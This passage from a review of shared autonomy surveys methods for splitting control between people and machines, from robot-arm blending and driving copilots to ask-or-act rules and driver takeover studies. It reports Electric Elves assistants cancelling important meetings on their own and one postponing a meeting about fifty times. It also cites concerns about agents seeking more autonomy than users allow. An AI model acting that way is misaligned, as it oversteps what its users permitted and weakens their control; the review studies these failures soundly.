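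Preferences differed in a harder task. Javdani and colleagues had 23 able-bodied people use a robot arm with a fork to spear one of three bites of food, and analysed data from 22 of them. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep pressing a button to switch between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy.

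Hindsight optimization was significantly faster, needed less joystick input, and led to more successful attempts than blending or direct control. Eight people never had to switch modes with it. Blending reduced joystick movement somewhat but was not significantly faster or more successful than direct control. People again felt less in control as the assistance increased, but this time they liked hindsight optimization significantly more than blending and ranked it higher.

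The timing of the help probably explains much of this. The hard part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. The blending system could not predict the goal confidently 69 percent of the time, and it took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help. By then the fork was usually in position. Hindsight optimization could turn the fork immediately, because every bite of food required it. The two studies also differed in their participants and joysticks, so they can't show that difficulty alone reversed the preference. Neither study included the disabled people for whom these arms are made.

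Full autonomy was the fastest method in the feeding study. On average, people ranked it below direct control, but the difference was not significant. The robot chose the bite itself, and one person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Speed and effort are therefore incomplete measures of assistance, since a developer who optimised only those would have chosen full autonomy.

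Hindsight optimization can also work when the person and the robot act separately. Javdani and colleagues had 28 people wrap gifts beside a robot that had to stamp the same four boxes. One version of the robot waited until it was 50 percent confident about the person's next box and then committed to a different one. The version with hindsight optimization kept revising its choice, and people spent less time waiting for it and less time with a hand too close to its arm. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that has committed to a box can use a better motion planner.

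### Learning to help without a list of goals

Hindsight optimization and most blending systems need a list of possible goals, a model of how people pursue them, and a model of how the machine moves. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that needs none of these. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. The program receives sensor readings and the person's current input, and it learns to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. It has no separate step for inferring a goal. If pushing left tends to precede success on the left, the program can learn that connection the same way it learns from sensor readings.

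The reward has two parts. The first is known in advance and covers what everybody wants, such as not crashing. The second comes from the person, who might only indicate at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded. The program can therefore practise the first part in simulation before a person spends time training it.

Reddy and colleagues' program discards the actions whose estimated value is too low and then picks the remaining action most similar to the person's input, rather than averaging the two parties' commands. A tolerance setting determines what counts as too low. If the best action is worth 10 points more than the worst, a tolerance of 0.6 keeps every action at least 4 points better than the worst. At 0 the program always takes the best action, and at 1 it always does what the person asked. The researchers call this setting α, but it works in the opposite direction to the α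 in the blending formula, where a higher number gives the machine more control.

They tried the method on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a marked site. The player could see the site, but the program, called the copilot, could not. Before testing the copilot with people, they paired it with simulated pilots, each with a particular fault.

| Simulated pilot | Landed at the site, alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed, alone | Crashed with copilot |
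|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, but slow to change its action | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Skilled, but sometimes picks the wrong action | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steers towards the site but ignores gravity | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The copilot alone landed at the site less than 3 percent of the time, because it had no information about where the site was. Paired with a slow but skilled pilot, it landed there ten times as often, which was about twice as often as that pilot managed alone. The pairs still fell far short of an ideal pilot that had the site's location, which landed there 72 percent of the time.

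Twelve people then played 30 rounds with the copilot and 30 without it. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with the copilot alone, the pairs landed more often but also crashed more often, because the copilot let people have their way even when they were wrong. Players found the copilot useful for avoiding crashes, but said it was somewhat inconsistent and stabilised the craft too much, which slowed the descent. Reddy and colleagues had to make the lander's legs sturdier for this study because the standard game was too hard for people.

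They also tested a real quadrotor drone with four people, who had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the camera had to face. The tolerance was 1 while a person was pressing a key and 0 otherwise, which this report calls traded control, with a handover at every key press. People typically turned the drone to face the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad. They succeeded far more often with the copilot than without it, but Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

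Dropping the list of goals has drawbacks. In the simulations, a copilot that had the list and a roughly correct model of the pilot performed better than one that had to work everything out from raw inputs. A copilot trained with one kind of pilot also didn't always suit another. The pilot that ignored gravity, for example, needed a copilot that had trained with it. People may also tire of giving feedback after every attempt. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) raises this objection and proposes learning corrections that the system adds to an existing way of acting.

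Losey describes another method that doesn't need a list, intended for people whose joystick has far fewer directions than the robot arm has joints. A neural network trained on recordings of the arm doing useful tasks learns to compress the arm's movements into a few numbers, which the joystick then supplies. The effect of a push depends on the situation. Pushing right might make the arm reach for a spatula, and once the arm is holding it, pushing down might make the arm stir. This makes a complicated arm easier to steer, although the person has to discover what each push does.

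### When the blend goes wrong

Suppose the woman actually wants the red cup, and her path was 16 centimetres too long because she was steering round a bottle that the cost function left out. The system still gives the blue cup a probability of 0.80, and α is still 0.6. To move the arm in her intended direction, (1, 0), she would need a joystick command of (1.6, −1.2) to cancel the robot's pull. That command is twice as long as her original command and points 37 degrees away from where she wants to go. If the joystick limits commands to a length of 1, she can't cancel the pull.

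In a well-designed system, this struggle would not last long. Her pushes away from the blue cup have a high excess cost for that cup, so its probability should fall and α should fall with it. A rule based only on distance lacks this correction, because being dragged towards the blue cup raises its confidence. Hindsight optimization can also resist a person even with the right goal. In the feeding study, small camera errors sometimes made the estimated position of a bite slightly wrong. When people tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such disagreements and reducing the help when they occur.

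Averaging two commands can fail even when each would be safe on its own. Suppose a person and a robot are steering a vehicle towards an obstacle that they could pass safely on either side. The person steers left, with a command of (−0.6, 0.8), and the robot steers right, with (0.6, 0.8). If α is 0.5, the average is (0, 0.8), which sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle. A better estimate of the destination would not prevent this, because the person and the robot may be heading for the same place.

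In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) argues that this problem is built into linear blending. The formula takes one future for the person and one for the robot, and never evaluates the combined command. His alternative considers many possible paths for the person, the robot and anything else that moves, and looks for the most probable combination. In the obstacle example, the robot has two routes that are almost equally good. When the person steers left, the robot's second choice, which also goes left, fits the person's path much better than its first. The system therefore chooses the left route, which is safe and is what the person wanted.

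A simpler remedy is to block any command that leads to a collision. Trautman argues against this with the example of a person steering a robot down a crowded hallway towards a service elevator. The person hears the signal for another elevator and knows that the crowd is about to leave through its doors, so she directs the robot straight ahead. The safeguard blocks her command because people are in the way, and the robot edges along the wall until it gets stuck beside the crowd. A system that still treated the path through the crowd as possible, though unlikely, could have followed her command.

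These examples are thought experiments, so they show that linear blending can fail but not how often it does. For his stronger claim, Trautman reports mathematical proofs, some of them in the earlier *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), that linear blending is a special case of his method and falls short on safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. But those proofs assume that his method has a good joint model of everybody's behaviour, which engineers have to approximate in practice. This may be why linear blending is still used. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, designs often still begin with it, although other researchers have applied Trautman's approach to wheelchairs.

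The other two methods avoid the obstacle problem in principle. Hindsight optimization averages costs instead of commands, and driving into an obstacle has a high cost whichever goal the person has. This works only if the cost function includes obstacles, which the one in Javdani's experiments did not. Reddy's copilot always picks one action from a list, so it can go left or right but does not average the two.

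### Sharing plans instead of steering commands

A command to go left and a command to go right can't be averaged, because each is part of a different plan and the average follows neither. Some researchers therefore share control at the level of plans instead of individual commands. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to arbitrate between a driver and an automated driving system.

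The system first describes the behaviour of the driver and the automated system in words. It measures how far the automated system's planned path goes forwards and sideways, and labels the path as stopping, turning, driving forward or slowing down. It describes the driver's braking with words such as "light" or "strong", and notes whether the driver is attentive. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, receives these descriptions with three camera images covering the last second. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then picks the driver's plan or the automated plan, or proposes another that combines them. A conventional planner turns the result into steering.

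In one scenario, an open car door blocks the lane, traffic is approaching, and the driver steers left across a solid yellow line, which a strict rule would forbid. The model inferred that the driver was avoiding the door and treated the crossing as temporary, with a return to the lane once it was safe. It combined that intention with the caution of the automated plan, whereas averaging the two paths would have lost both.

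Nguyen and colleagues tested the arbitration in a driving simulator with a scripted driver whose plans were correct 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. They compared it with a rule of always obeying the driver and with a decision tree that a language model had written.

| Driver's plans that were correct | Correct choices when always obeying the driver | Decision tree | SAFe-Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
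| 75% | 75% | 59% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 93% |
| 25% | 25% | 62% | 90% |

SAFe-Copilot never rejected a correct plan from the driver, but it sometimes accepted wrong ones. With the least reliable driver, one in five of the plans it accepted was wrong. Like Reddy's copilot, it lets some human errors through in return for not overruling people who are right.

In a second test, on 180 simulated scenarios from the Bench2Drive benchmark, the system asked for human input when its automated plans were inconsistent with each other or changed abruptly. This reduced the collision rate from 46.1 to 38.9 percent and raised route completion from 65.5 to 74.2 percent, compared with the same automated driver alone. Many of the gains came from unusual situations such as construction zones and badly parked vehicles. Although the benchmark scenarios are deliberately hard, a car that collides in more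 than a third of them is still far from ready for public roads.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed 40 scenarios to 38 people, who agreed with the system's decision 92 percent of the time. That figure appears to include the 6.6 percent of answers in which people said they had a better plan but found the system's acceptable. Without those, about 86 percent of answers rated the decision as equal to or better than the person's own. The participants were young, with an average of 3.3 years of driving experience, and they judged the decisions from still images and text without driving with the system. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive tests with people in control to future work. Such tests matter because people in the grasping study finished faster with hindsight optimization but still leaned towards the system that left them feeling more in control.

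## Rules for deciding who acts, asks or waits

Blending suits tasks in which the person is also steering. An email assistant doesn't get a steady stream of commands, so it has to judge from what it sees whether to act, ask first or leave the user alone. Eric Horvitz gave the best-known rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which describes LookOut, a program that scanned incoming messages and offered to add meetings to the user's calendar.

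### When a guess is good enough

From the text of a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Suppose the possible results have these values:

| | The user wants to schedule a meeting | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| The program fills in the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| The program does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.4 even to a user who wants the meeting scheduled, because she can still do it by hand. So a, the gain from acting if the goal is real, is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. And b, the loss from acting if the goal is not real, is 1 − 0 = 1. On average, acting pays when p × a is larger than (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to:

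p > p* = b / (a + b)

Here p* is 1/1.6, or 0.625. A program that thinks a meeting is slightly more likely than not should still do nothing, because a wrong guess does more harm than a correct guess does good.

The threshold changes a lot with the harm. If the user can remove a wrong entry with one click, b might fall to 0.1, which lowers p* to 0.14. If the program would also email an invitation to a client, b might rise to 9, which raises p* to 0.94. The rule can therefore account for reversibility, which the ten-level scale leaves out.

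Horvitz also let the program ask the user. Suppose asking is always worth 0.8, because the user gets the right result but loses a little to the interruption. Doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p, which drops below 0.8 once p passes 0.33, and acting is worth p. The program therefore waits when p is below 0.33, asks when p is between 0.33 and 0.8, and acts when p is above 0.8. At 0.7 it asks, but it would act if it had no way to ask.

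If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.7, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.7. If the question is worth less than 0.625, the program should never ask, because either acting or doing nothing will always be better. LookOut also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and waited longer for longer messages.

### When nobody answers

Assigning a fixed value to asking assumes that the person will answer. The builders of Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California, encountered cases where no answer came. Each assistant handled one researcher's meetings and other group chores. An early version learned from examples when to ask its owner, and it acted on its own if the owner didn't reply in time.

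*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes mistakes made by AI assistants that managed their owners' meetings. One assistant cancelled its owner's meeting with his division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its owner missed the time limit. A third postponed a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time, without considering the people who were waiting.

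Earlier assistants decided once whether to ask, then followed a crude rule for what came next. Scerri and colleagues replaced this with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets out who may decide, for how long, and what the assistant does to gain more time. A strategy's value depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to have answered by a given moment, and how much the delay harms everyone else.

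For example, suppose a researcher is late and her colleagues are sitting in the meeting room. Her decision about the meeting would be worth 10 points and her assistant's 6. She has an even chance of answering in any five minutes. Waiting subtracts 1 point for the first five minutes, 3 more for the next five, and 8 more for every five minutes after that. The assistant can also announce a short postponement, which subtracts 1 point, but waiting for the next five minutes then subtracts nothing because people can go back to their desks.

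| Strategy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 3.5 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 7 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, postpone, wait five more, then decide | 7.5 |

The third row, for instance, is 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 7. Asking with no time limit is the worst of the four plans, even though the researcher's decision is much better than her assistant's. Delaying once to gain time is worthwhile here, but doing so fifty times would not be. The early assistant couldn't distinguish between the two because its calculation had no term for other people's time.

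Scerri and colleagues computed their strategies with Markov decision processes, a standard model for planning a series of actions when chance affects the results. These strategies depend on an accurate estimate of how fast people answer, which varies widely even among drivers whose car signals them to take over.

Delay can be dangerous when a car on a motorway needs a person to take over. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015), the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein set a condition for safe transfers: whoever is in control must always be able to handle the situation. The car must therefore ask for help while it can still drive the road ahead, keep driving until the person is ready, and have somewhere safe to stop if she never is.

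The autopilot of flight 006 broke this condition when it reached its limit and stayed in control. A good average is not enough to meet the condition, because a strategy can perform well across a thousand transfers overall and still include a few that nobody completes. That is acceptable for meetings but not for cars. The condition is hard to meet because the machine has to detect its limits before it reaches them.

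### When both sides can switch

In the systems above, the machine chooses whether to involve the person. With many robots, the person can also switch control at any time, and their choices may conflict. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) studied this with a small wheeled robot of the kind that might search a damaged building. The operator could drive it with a joypad, or click on a map and let it drive itself. A program could also switch control between the operator and the robot.

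The program needed a sign that whoever was driving was doing badly. It ran a route planner on a map without any unexpected obstacles, took the forward speed that the planner recommended, and subtracted the robot's actual speed. Robots often slow down for a moment for good reasons, so the program smoothed this error over time:

smoothed error = 0.06 × newest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

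The researchers chose a smoothing weight of 0.06 and an error limit of 0.07 metres per second because these values best reproduced the switches operators had made in an earlier experiment. If a robot gets stuck and the error jumps from zero to its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, the smoothed error crosses the limit after about 20 updates.

In a pilot test, this rule switched control far too often. The final version used graded categories (small, medium and large errors) instead of a sharp limit. It also never switched control while the robot was reversing, because a driver who is backing up is probably already correcting the problem.

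Sixteen people then drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. The researchers disrupted the autonomous controller with sensor noise and the human driver with puzzles about rotated shapes, one at a time. Later, 12 people drove a real robot around part of a university building, looking for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for victims. The table gives the average time for the driving task in seconds.

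| Who could switch | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joypad only) | not compared | 366.3 |
| Operator only | 418.5 | 327.9 |
| Program only | 392.3 | not tested |
| Operator and program | 374.2 | 349.5 |

In the simulation, people were significantly faster and reported less workload when the program could switch. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". But the same people had done the operator-only runs in the same maze seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may be due to practice, as Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. When both the operator and the program could switch, the program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and it made none for four people.

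In the experiment with the real robot, each person tried every arrangement, in varying order, and the program's advantage disappeared. Operator-only switching was significantly faster than the joypad alone. With the program added, the time fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict for control. The program treated the next point on the route as the operator's goal. Some operators left the route to look around, for example by moving closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the program could misclassify this as bad driving and switch. The counts fit this explanation. Operators made about 9 switches per run when only they could switch, and almost 12 when the program could also switch, in addition to the program's own 3.4. The program was meant to reduce operators' work but seems to have increased it.

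Runs in which the program switched more often also took longer, but the switches may not have caused the delay. The program switches when the robot is slow, so a slow run would have more switches even if they did no harm.

A less sensitive program would have interfered with the operators less, but it would also have been slower to help someone who was stuck. The interference came from a wrong guess about the operator's goal. The same error can occur in blending, where the system pulls against the person, but a switching system takes the controls away.

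### Takeovers as a game

Chiou's program did not account for the attention that each switch takes from the operator. Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan assign a cost to each switch in a series of mathematical models. *Flip Co-op* (2025) adapts games in which an attacker and a defender keep seizing control of the same system into a game between partners who want to minimise the same total cost. Banik and Hovakimyan developed this game further in two 2026 papers, *Flip-Team* and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*.

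At each step, the person and the machine can each stay idle or ask for a change of control. When the person is in control, the machine gets control only if both agree. When the machine is in control, the person always gets control if both agree, and gets it with probability p when acting alone. Taking part in a change lowers the person's utility by h, mainly because of the effort of getting back into the task, and lowers the machine's by m.

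Let D be the extra cost to come if the machine is in control from now on instead of the person. Leaving out costs that are the same in every case, the three sensible options are:

| Option while the machine is in control | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | D |
| The person overrides it alone | h + (1 − p) × D |
| Both agree that the person takes over | h + m |

Overriding is better than leaving things alone when D is more than h/p. It is better than an agreed takeover when D is less than m/(1 − p). Both can be true only if p is at least

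h / (h + m)

With h = 0.3 and m = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the machine should keep control while D is below about 0.43. The person should override when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and above 0.67 the machine should also ask for the takeover. The formula has the same form as Horvitz's, but it uses the probability that the person will step in instead of a probability about what the person wants.

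A designer could use the threshold to check whether the system should rely on a user to rescue it. If her tendency to override the system is below the threshold, it shouldn't, and Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting her or making it easier for her to take over. They estimate the tendency by counting how often she overrode the system on earlier occasions when it had control and wasn't asking for help.

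The published switching rule has a flaw below the threshold, though this doesn't affect the threshold itself. When p is 0.3, the rule calls for an agreed takeover as soon as D passes 0.29. But if D is 0.4, leaving the machine in control gives a loss of 0.4 and the takeover gives a loss of 0.5, so the machine should stay in control until D reaches 0.5. The proof in *Flip-Team* compares an agreed takeover with a lone override, but not with doing nothing.

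*Principled Authority Switching* defines p as the person's tendency to override, while *Flip-Team* uses the same formulas but defines p as the chance that an attempt to override succeeds. The formulas fit the second definition better, because the person spends effort h whether or not control changes hands, and somebody who never tried to take over would have spent none. A low tendency to override may call for an alert, but a low chance of success means that the override button doesn't work properly and needs fixing.

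No real person has tested the model in these papers. In a simulated task of lowering a drone to a set height, Banik and Hovakimyan compared total costs:

| Who controlled the drone | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Always the machine | 45.6 |
| Always the simulated person | 43.2 |
| The person whenever the error passed a fixed limit | 55.3 |
| Whoever the game chose | 40.5 |

The game's choices had a cost 6 percent lower than leaving the person in control and 11 percent lower than leaving the machine in control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 percent, which contradicts its own results. Switching at a fixed limit, based on error alone, did worse than never switching. Chiou's first, oversensitive program had a similar problem.

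In a lane-keeping example in *Flip-Team*, the game cut the worst-case penalty by almost 19 percent compared with the machine alone, but by only a little over 1 percent compared with the person alone. Most of the benefit in that example came from letting the person drive.

### Separating the proposal from the action

In a takeover game, whoever has control acts directly. Many systems add a step before acting, in which one party proposes an action and the other approves, changes or rejects it. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) model that step in *From Proposal to Execution*.

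The model first pairs what the machine is doing with what the person is doing. The machine can carry out an action, advise it, request authorization for it or stay passive. The person can carry out an action, evaluate a proposed one, ask for advice or stay passive. This pair and the context determine how the proposal will be resolved. The context consists of how much authority each party has and how much attention the person has to spare. Nothing happens in the world until the resolution is determined.

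Suppose a robot suggests crossing a bridge. If the operator is paying attention, she accepts or rejects the suggestion. If she isn't, the suggestion may lapse, and the robot then follows a fallback plan. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary planning model could produce the same behaviour by including her response in its predictions about the world. Keeping approval separate lets a designer change who has to approve what without rewriting the model's information about bridges, and lets many actions share one approval rule.

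An earlier outline by the same researchers, *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (2026), treats the person's attention as something the plan can affect. When an operator's engagement is falling, the machine compares delaying, seeking confirmation and carrying on alone, partly by how each would affect her engagement later. Asking about a trivial matter can then be a bad idea even when the question barely disturbs her now, because the machine may need her attention for snow on the bridge in ten minutes. Horvitz's fixed value of 0.8 does not account for this later effect.

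The outline's proofs and experiments are in a longer paper. The fuller model assumes that the machine can observe the context, including the person's attention, which is difficult to measure even in a cockpit or a car.

### Predicting when people will step in

A designer can also record when people step in, instead of calculating when they should. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each used a web-browsing AI agent to complete 20 tasks, such as finding a flight or checking a trade-in price. Users could pause the agent, act themselves and let it resume. They mostly stepped in to correct errors, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, or deal with web pages the agent couldn't operate.

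Guo and colleagues grouped the users by how they intervened. One group almost never intervened, a second intervened often, a third intervened briefly and gave control back, and a fourth intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. The researchers also trained language models to predict, before each step the agent took, whether the user would intervene, and adapted some of the models to particular groups.

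| Prediction method | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Never expect an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always expect one | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra training | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 85.3% | 0.302 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. The trained model is right on the same number of steps as a rule that never predicts an intervention. It finds some interventions, which that rule can't, but its F1 score is only slightly better than that of asking every time. The test set had 251 steps, about 37 of them interventions, so small differences between models mean very little.

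Guo and colleagues also report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but these figures are percentage points. They are measured from untrained versions, which did much worse than always predicting that no intervention would happen. The commercial models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how current ones would perform.

PlowPilot, a browser agent built on this model, asks the user to step in only when the model predicts that she would want to. Sixteen people used it and answered six questions about it, including on effort, control and speed. Their ratings were on average 36.8 percent more favourable than those for the older agent, which lacked the predictions.

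This before-and-after comparison is weak. Twenty participants rated the older agent in the first round. Only four of them came back to try PlowPilot, and people who agree to a second round may well like such tools more than people who don't. The other 12 people who tried PlowPilot were new and had never used the older agent. Nobody used both versions in random order during the same period.

Guo and colleagues justify pooling the two groups with a test that found no significant difference between them. One group had only four people, so the test would miss all but very large differences. For two of the six questions, they report only that p was above 0.01, so those differences may have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

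Comparing a system with results collected earlier can be misleading. In Chiou's work with robots, the switching program looked clearly better when compared with ratings and times from seven months before, but no better than the operator alone when the same people tried both in one experiment.

Even if PlowPilot is better, the study can't show that good timing is the reason. PlowPilot may interrupt people less than an agent that keeps checking with them. A useful control would be a third version that asks as often as PlowPilot but at random moments. If users liked that version as much as PlowPilot, the predictions would be adding nothing.

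A deeper problem with learning from what users do is that they don't intervene when they overlook a mistake, so the model learns that such moments need no interruption. The captain of flight 006, for example, didn't intervene while the control wheel was slowly turning. Such a model can learn to spare people unwanted questions, but it won't warn them about errors that users regularly miss.

### Where the rules fail for software agents

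*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that rules from the older transfer-of-control models should govern when a modern agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorization or returns control. In the paper's example, a personal assistant may move a routine appointment by itself but should not cancel an important meeting, a mistake Electric Elves made more than twenty years ago. According to the paper, the models would also have to account for uncertain results from tools, whether an action can be reversed, what the agent is permitted to do, and whether the person is available.

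Permissions don't fit Horvitz's rule. If a traveller has forbidden her agent to buy tickets, it would still buy one under the rule if p were high enough, because the rule treats her prohibition as one more disadvantage to weigh against the benefits. The rule works only for choosing among actions she already allows. The probability is also harder to estimate than it was in 1999. LookOut had to estimate the probability of only one goal, while an instruction like "tidy up the project folder" could mean any number of things. If a language model estimates the odds, its stated confidence may not match how often it is right, and it may ask a poor question even when it correctly decides to ask.

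In the takeover games, control changes hands cleanly between steps. But a user who stops an agent may find that it has already sent an email or moved half the files. Mirsky and colleagues note that a system has to allow for actions that are under way when control moves. For work of this kind, D would have to include the effort of picking up a half-finished job, which could make a takeover a bad idea just when the agent is doing something wrong.

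Chiou's program could compare the robot's speed with an ideal speed. There is no ideal speed for writing a report or fixing code, so a rule that switched control whenever an agent was slow would interrupt agents that were checking their work carefully as well as those that were stuck.

Assigning the same penalty to every question looks just as doubtful once an agent asks forty times in an afternoon. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests burden people, and a burdened user's fortieth answer is probably less useful than her first. Shekhar and colleagues propose planning around the user's attention, which would address this in principle. In practice, a coding agent can't tell from a click on "approve" whether she read the command.

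Most of the takeover models also give the person and the machine the same costs, although *Flip Co-op* includes a version for partners whose preferences differ somewhat. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing tasks may produce one that treats every question as a delay. Mirsky and colleagues raise a related worry about agents that can predict how their behaviour affects how much autonomy users later give them. They insist that an agent must not seek more autonomy instead of respecting the limits the user has chosen.

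All of these rules give the person's decision a high value, such as the 10 points for the late researcher. That is fair when she knows why the meeting matters. But if an agent has worked alone for an hour and then asks her to choose between two database repairs she has never seen, her decision may be no better than the agent's. Mirsky and colleagues point out that handing a problem to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it.

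## What happens when a person must take over

A person may be poorly prepared to take over from a machine that has worked well for the past hour. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in cars with conditional automation. Such a car drives itself on certain roads while the driver can read or watch a film, but she must take over when the car reaches a limit.

### From the warning to steady driving

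Suppose a woman is reading on her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings, and the car sounds a warning. Her response has several steps, some of which overlap.

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hears it and realises that it is meant for her | When her eyes first leave the phone |
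| Eyes | Looks at the road | When her gaze reaches the road |
| Hands and feet | Puts the phone down and reaches for the wheel and pedals | When her hands touch the wheel |
| Understanding | Sees the roadworks and the lorry beside her | Whether and when she checks the mirrors |
| Choosing | Decides to brake rather than change lanes | Usually nothing directly |
| First action | Brakes or steers | When the brake pedal moves by 10 percent or the wheel turns by 2 degrees |
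| Steady control | Settles into normal driving | How much the car wanders in its lane and how often she corrects it |

Most experiments report the takeover time, which runs from the warning to the driver's first action. The time budget runs from the warning to the moment the car reaches a situation it can't handle. If a driver brakes three seconds after the warning, and the car would reach roadworks it can't handle after ten, the takeover time is three seconds and the time budget is ten. The takeover time doesn't include the time the driver needs to regain steady control. It may also exclude the time she needs to understand the situation, because a frightened driver can brake before she knows what is in front of her.

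### How quickly drivers act

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds.

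The range is wide partly because the experiments gave people very different tasks. In one, drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because they change one thing at a time.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
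|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A warning that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
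| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning* | 1.41 seconds faster |

Each row with an asterisk is based on five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around seventy.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of the takeover time, so the effects multiply. The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a baseline driver, who is looking at a mounted screen when an audible warning announces an urgent problem on an otherwise empty road. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to consider other road users multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the predicted time is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds.

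If the situation is also not urgent, the model multiplies the time by another 1.59, which gives about 5.2 seconds. The driver acts later because she has more time, not because her reflexes are slower, and she may use that time to check her mirrors or adjust her seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. A very short takeover time may only mean that the car warned the driver too late, so they advise designers not to treat a low average as a goal in itself.

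The averages also make takeovers look safer than they are. Many experiments left out drivers who never responded. Participants often took over several times in one session, and practice made them faster. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, but simulators may make takeovers look slower than they would be on the road, since people in a simulator have less reason to hurry.

### When nothing is urgent

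Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested routine, non-emergency takeovers, like the one a driver makes before leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Twenty-six people, aged 20 to 52, sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour. They either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to resume control.

Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control from an automated car, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). The slowest driver would have covered 800 metres before taking control. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly than those who were watching the automated driving, and their response times varied more.

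Earlier experiments could hardly have found such a spread in takeover times, because they gave drivers so little time. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reviews 25 papers whose time budgets averaged 6.4 seconds. If a simulated car reaches a stranded vehicle after seven seconds, the experiment can't record a takeover time of twenty seconds. A designer who used the average from such experiments for every takeover would rush people who have no reason to hurry, and some would start driving before they understood the traffic.

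The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but may not have needed that long, and may just have wanted to finish a paragraph. Designers still have to plan for such people, because the car can't easily tell whether a silent driver is unhurried, confused or asleep. *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a University of Southampton press release about the experiment, also concludes that designers should look at the whole range of times and not just the average.

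### Acting is not the same as recovering

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured what happens after a driver regains control. Participants sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver had to drive for a minute before the automation came back on.

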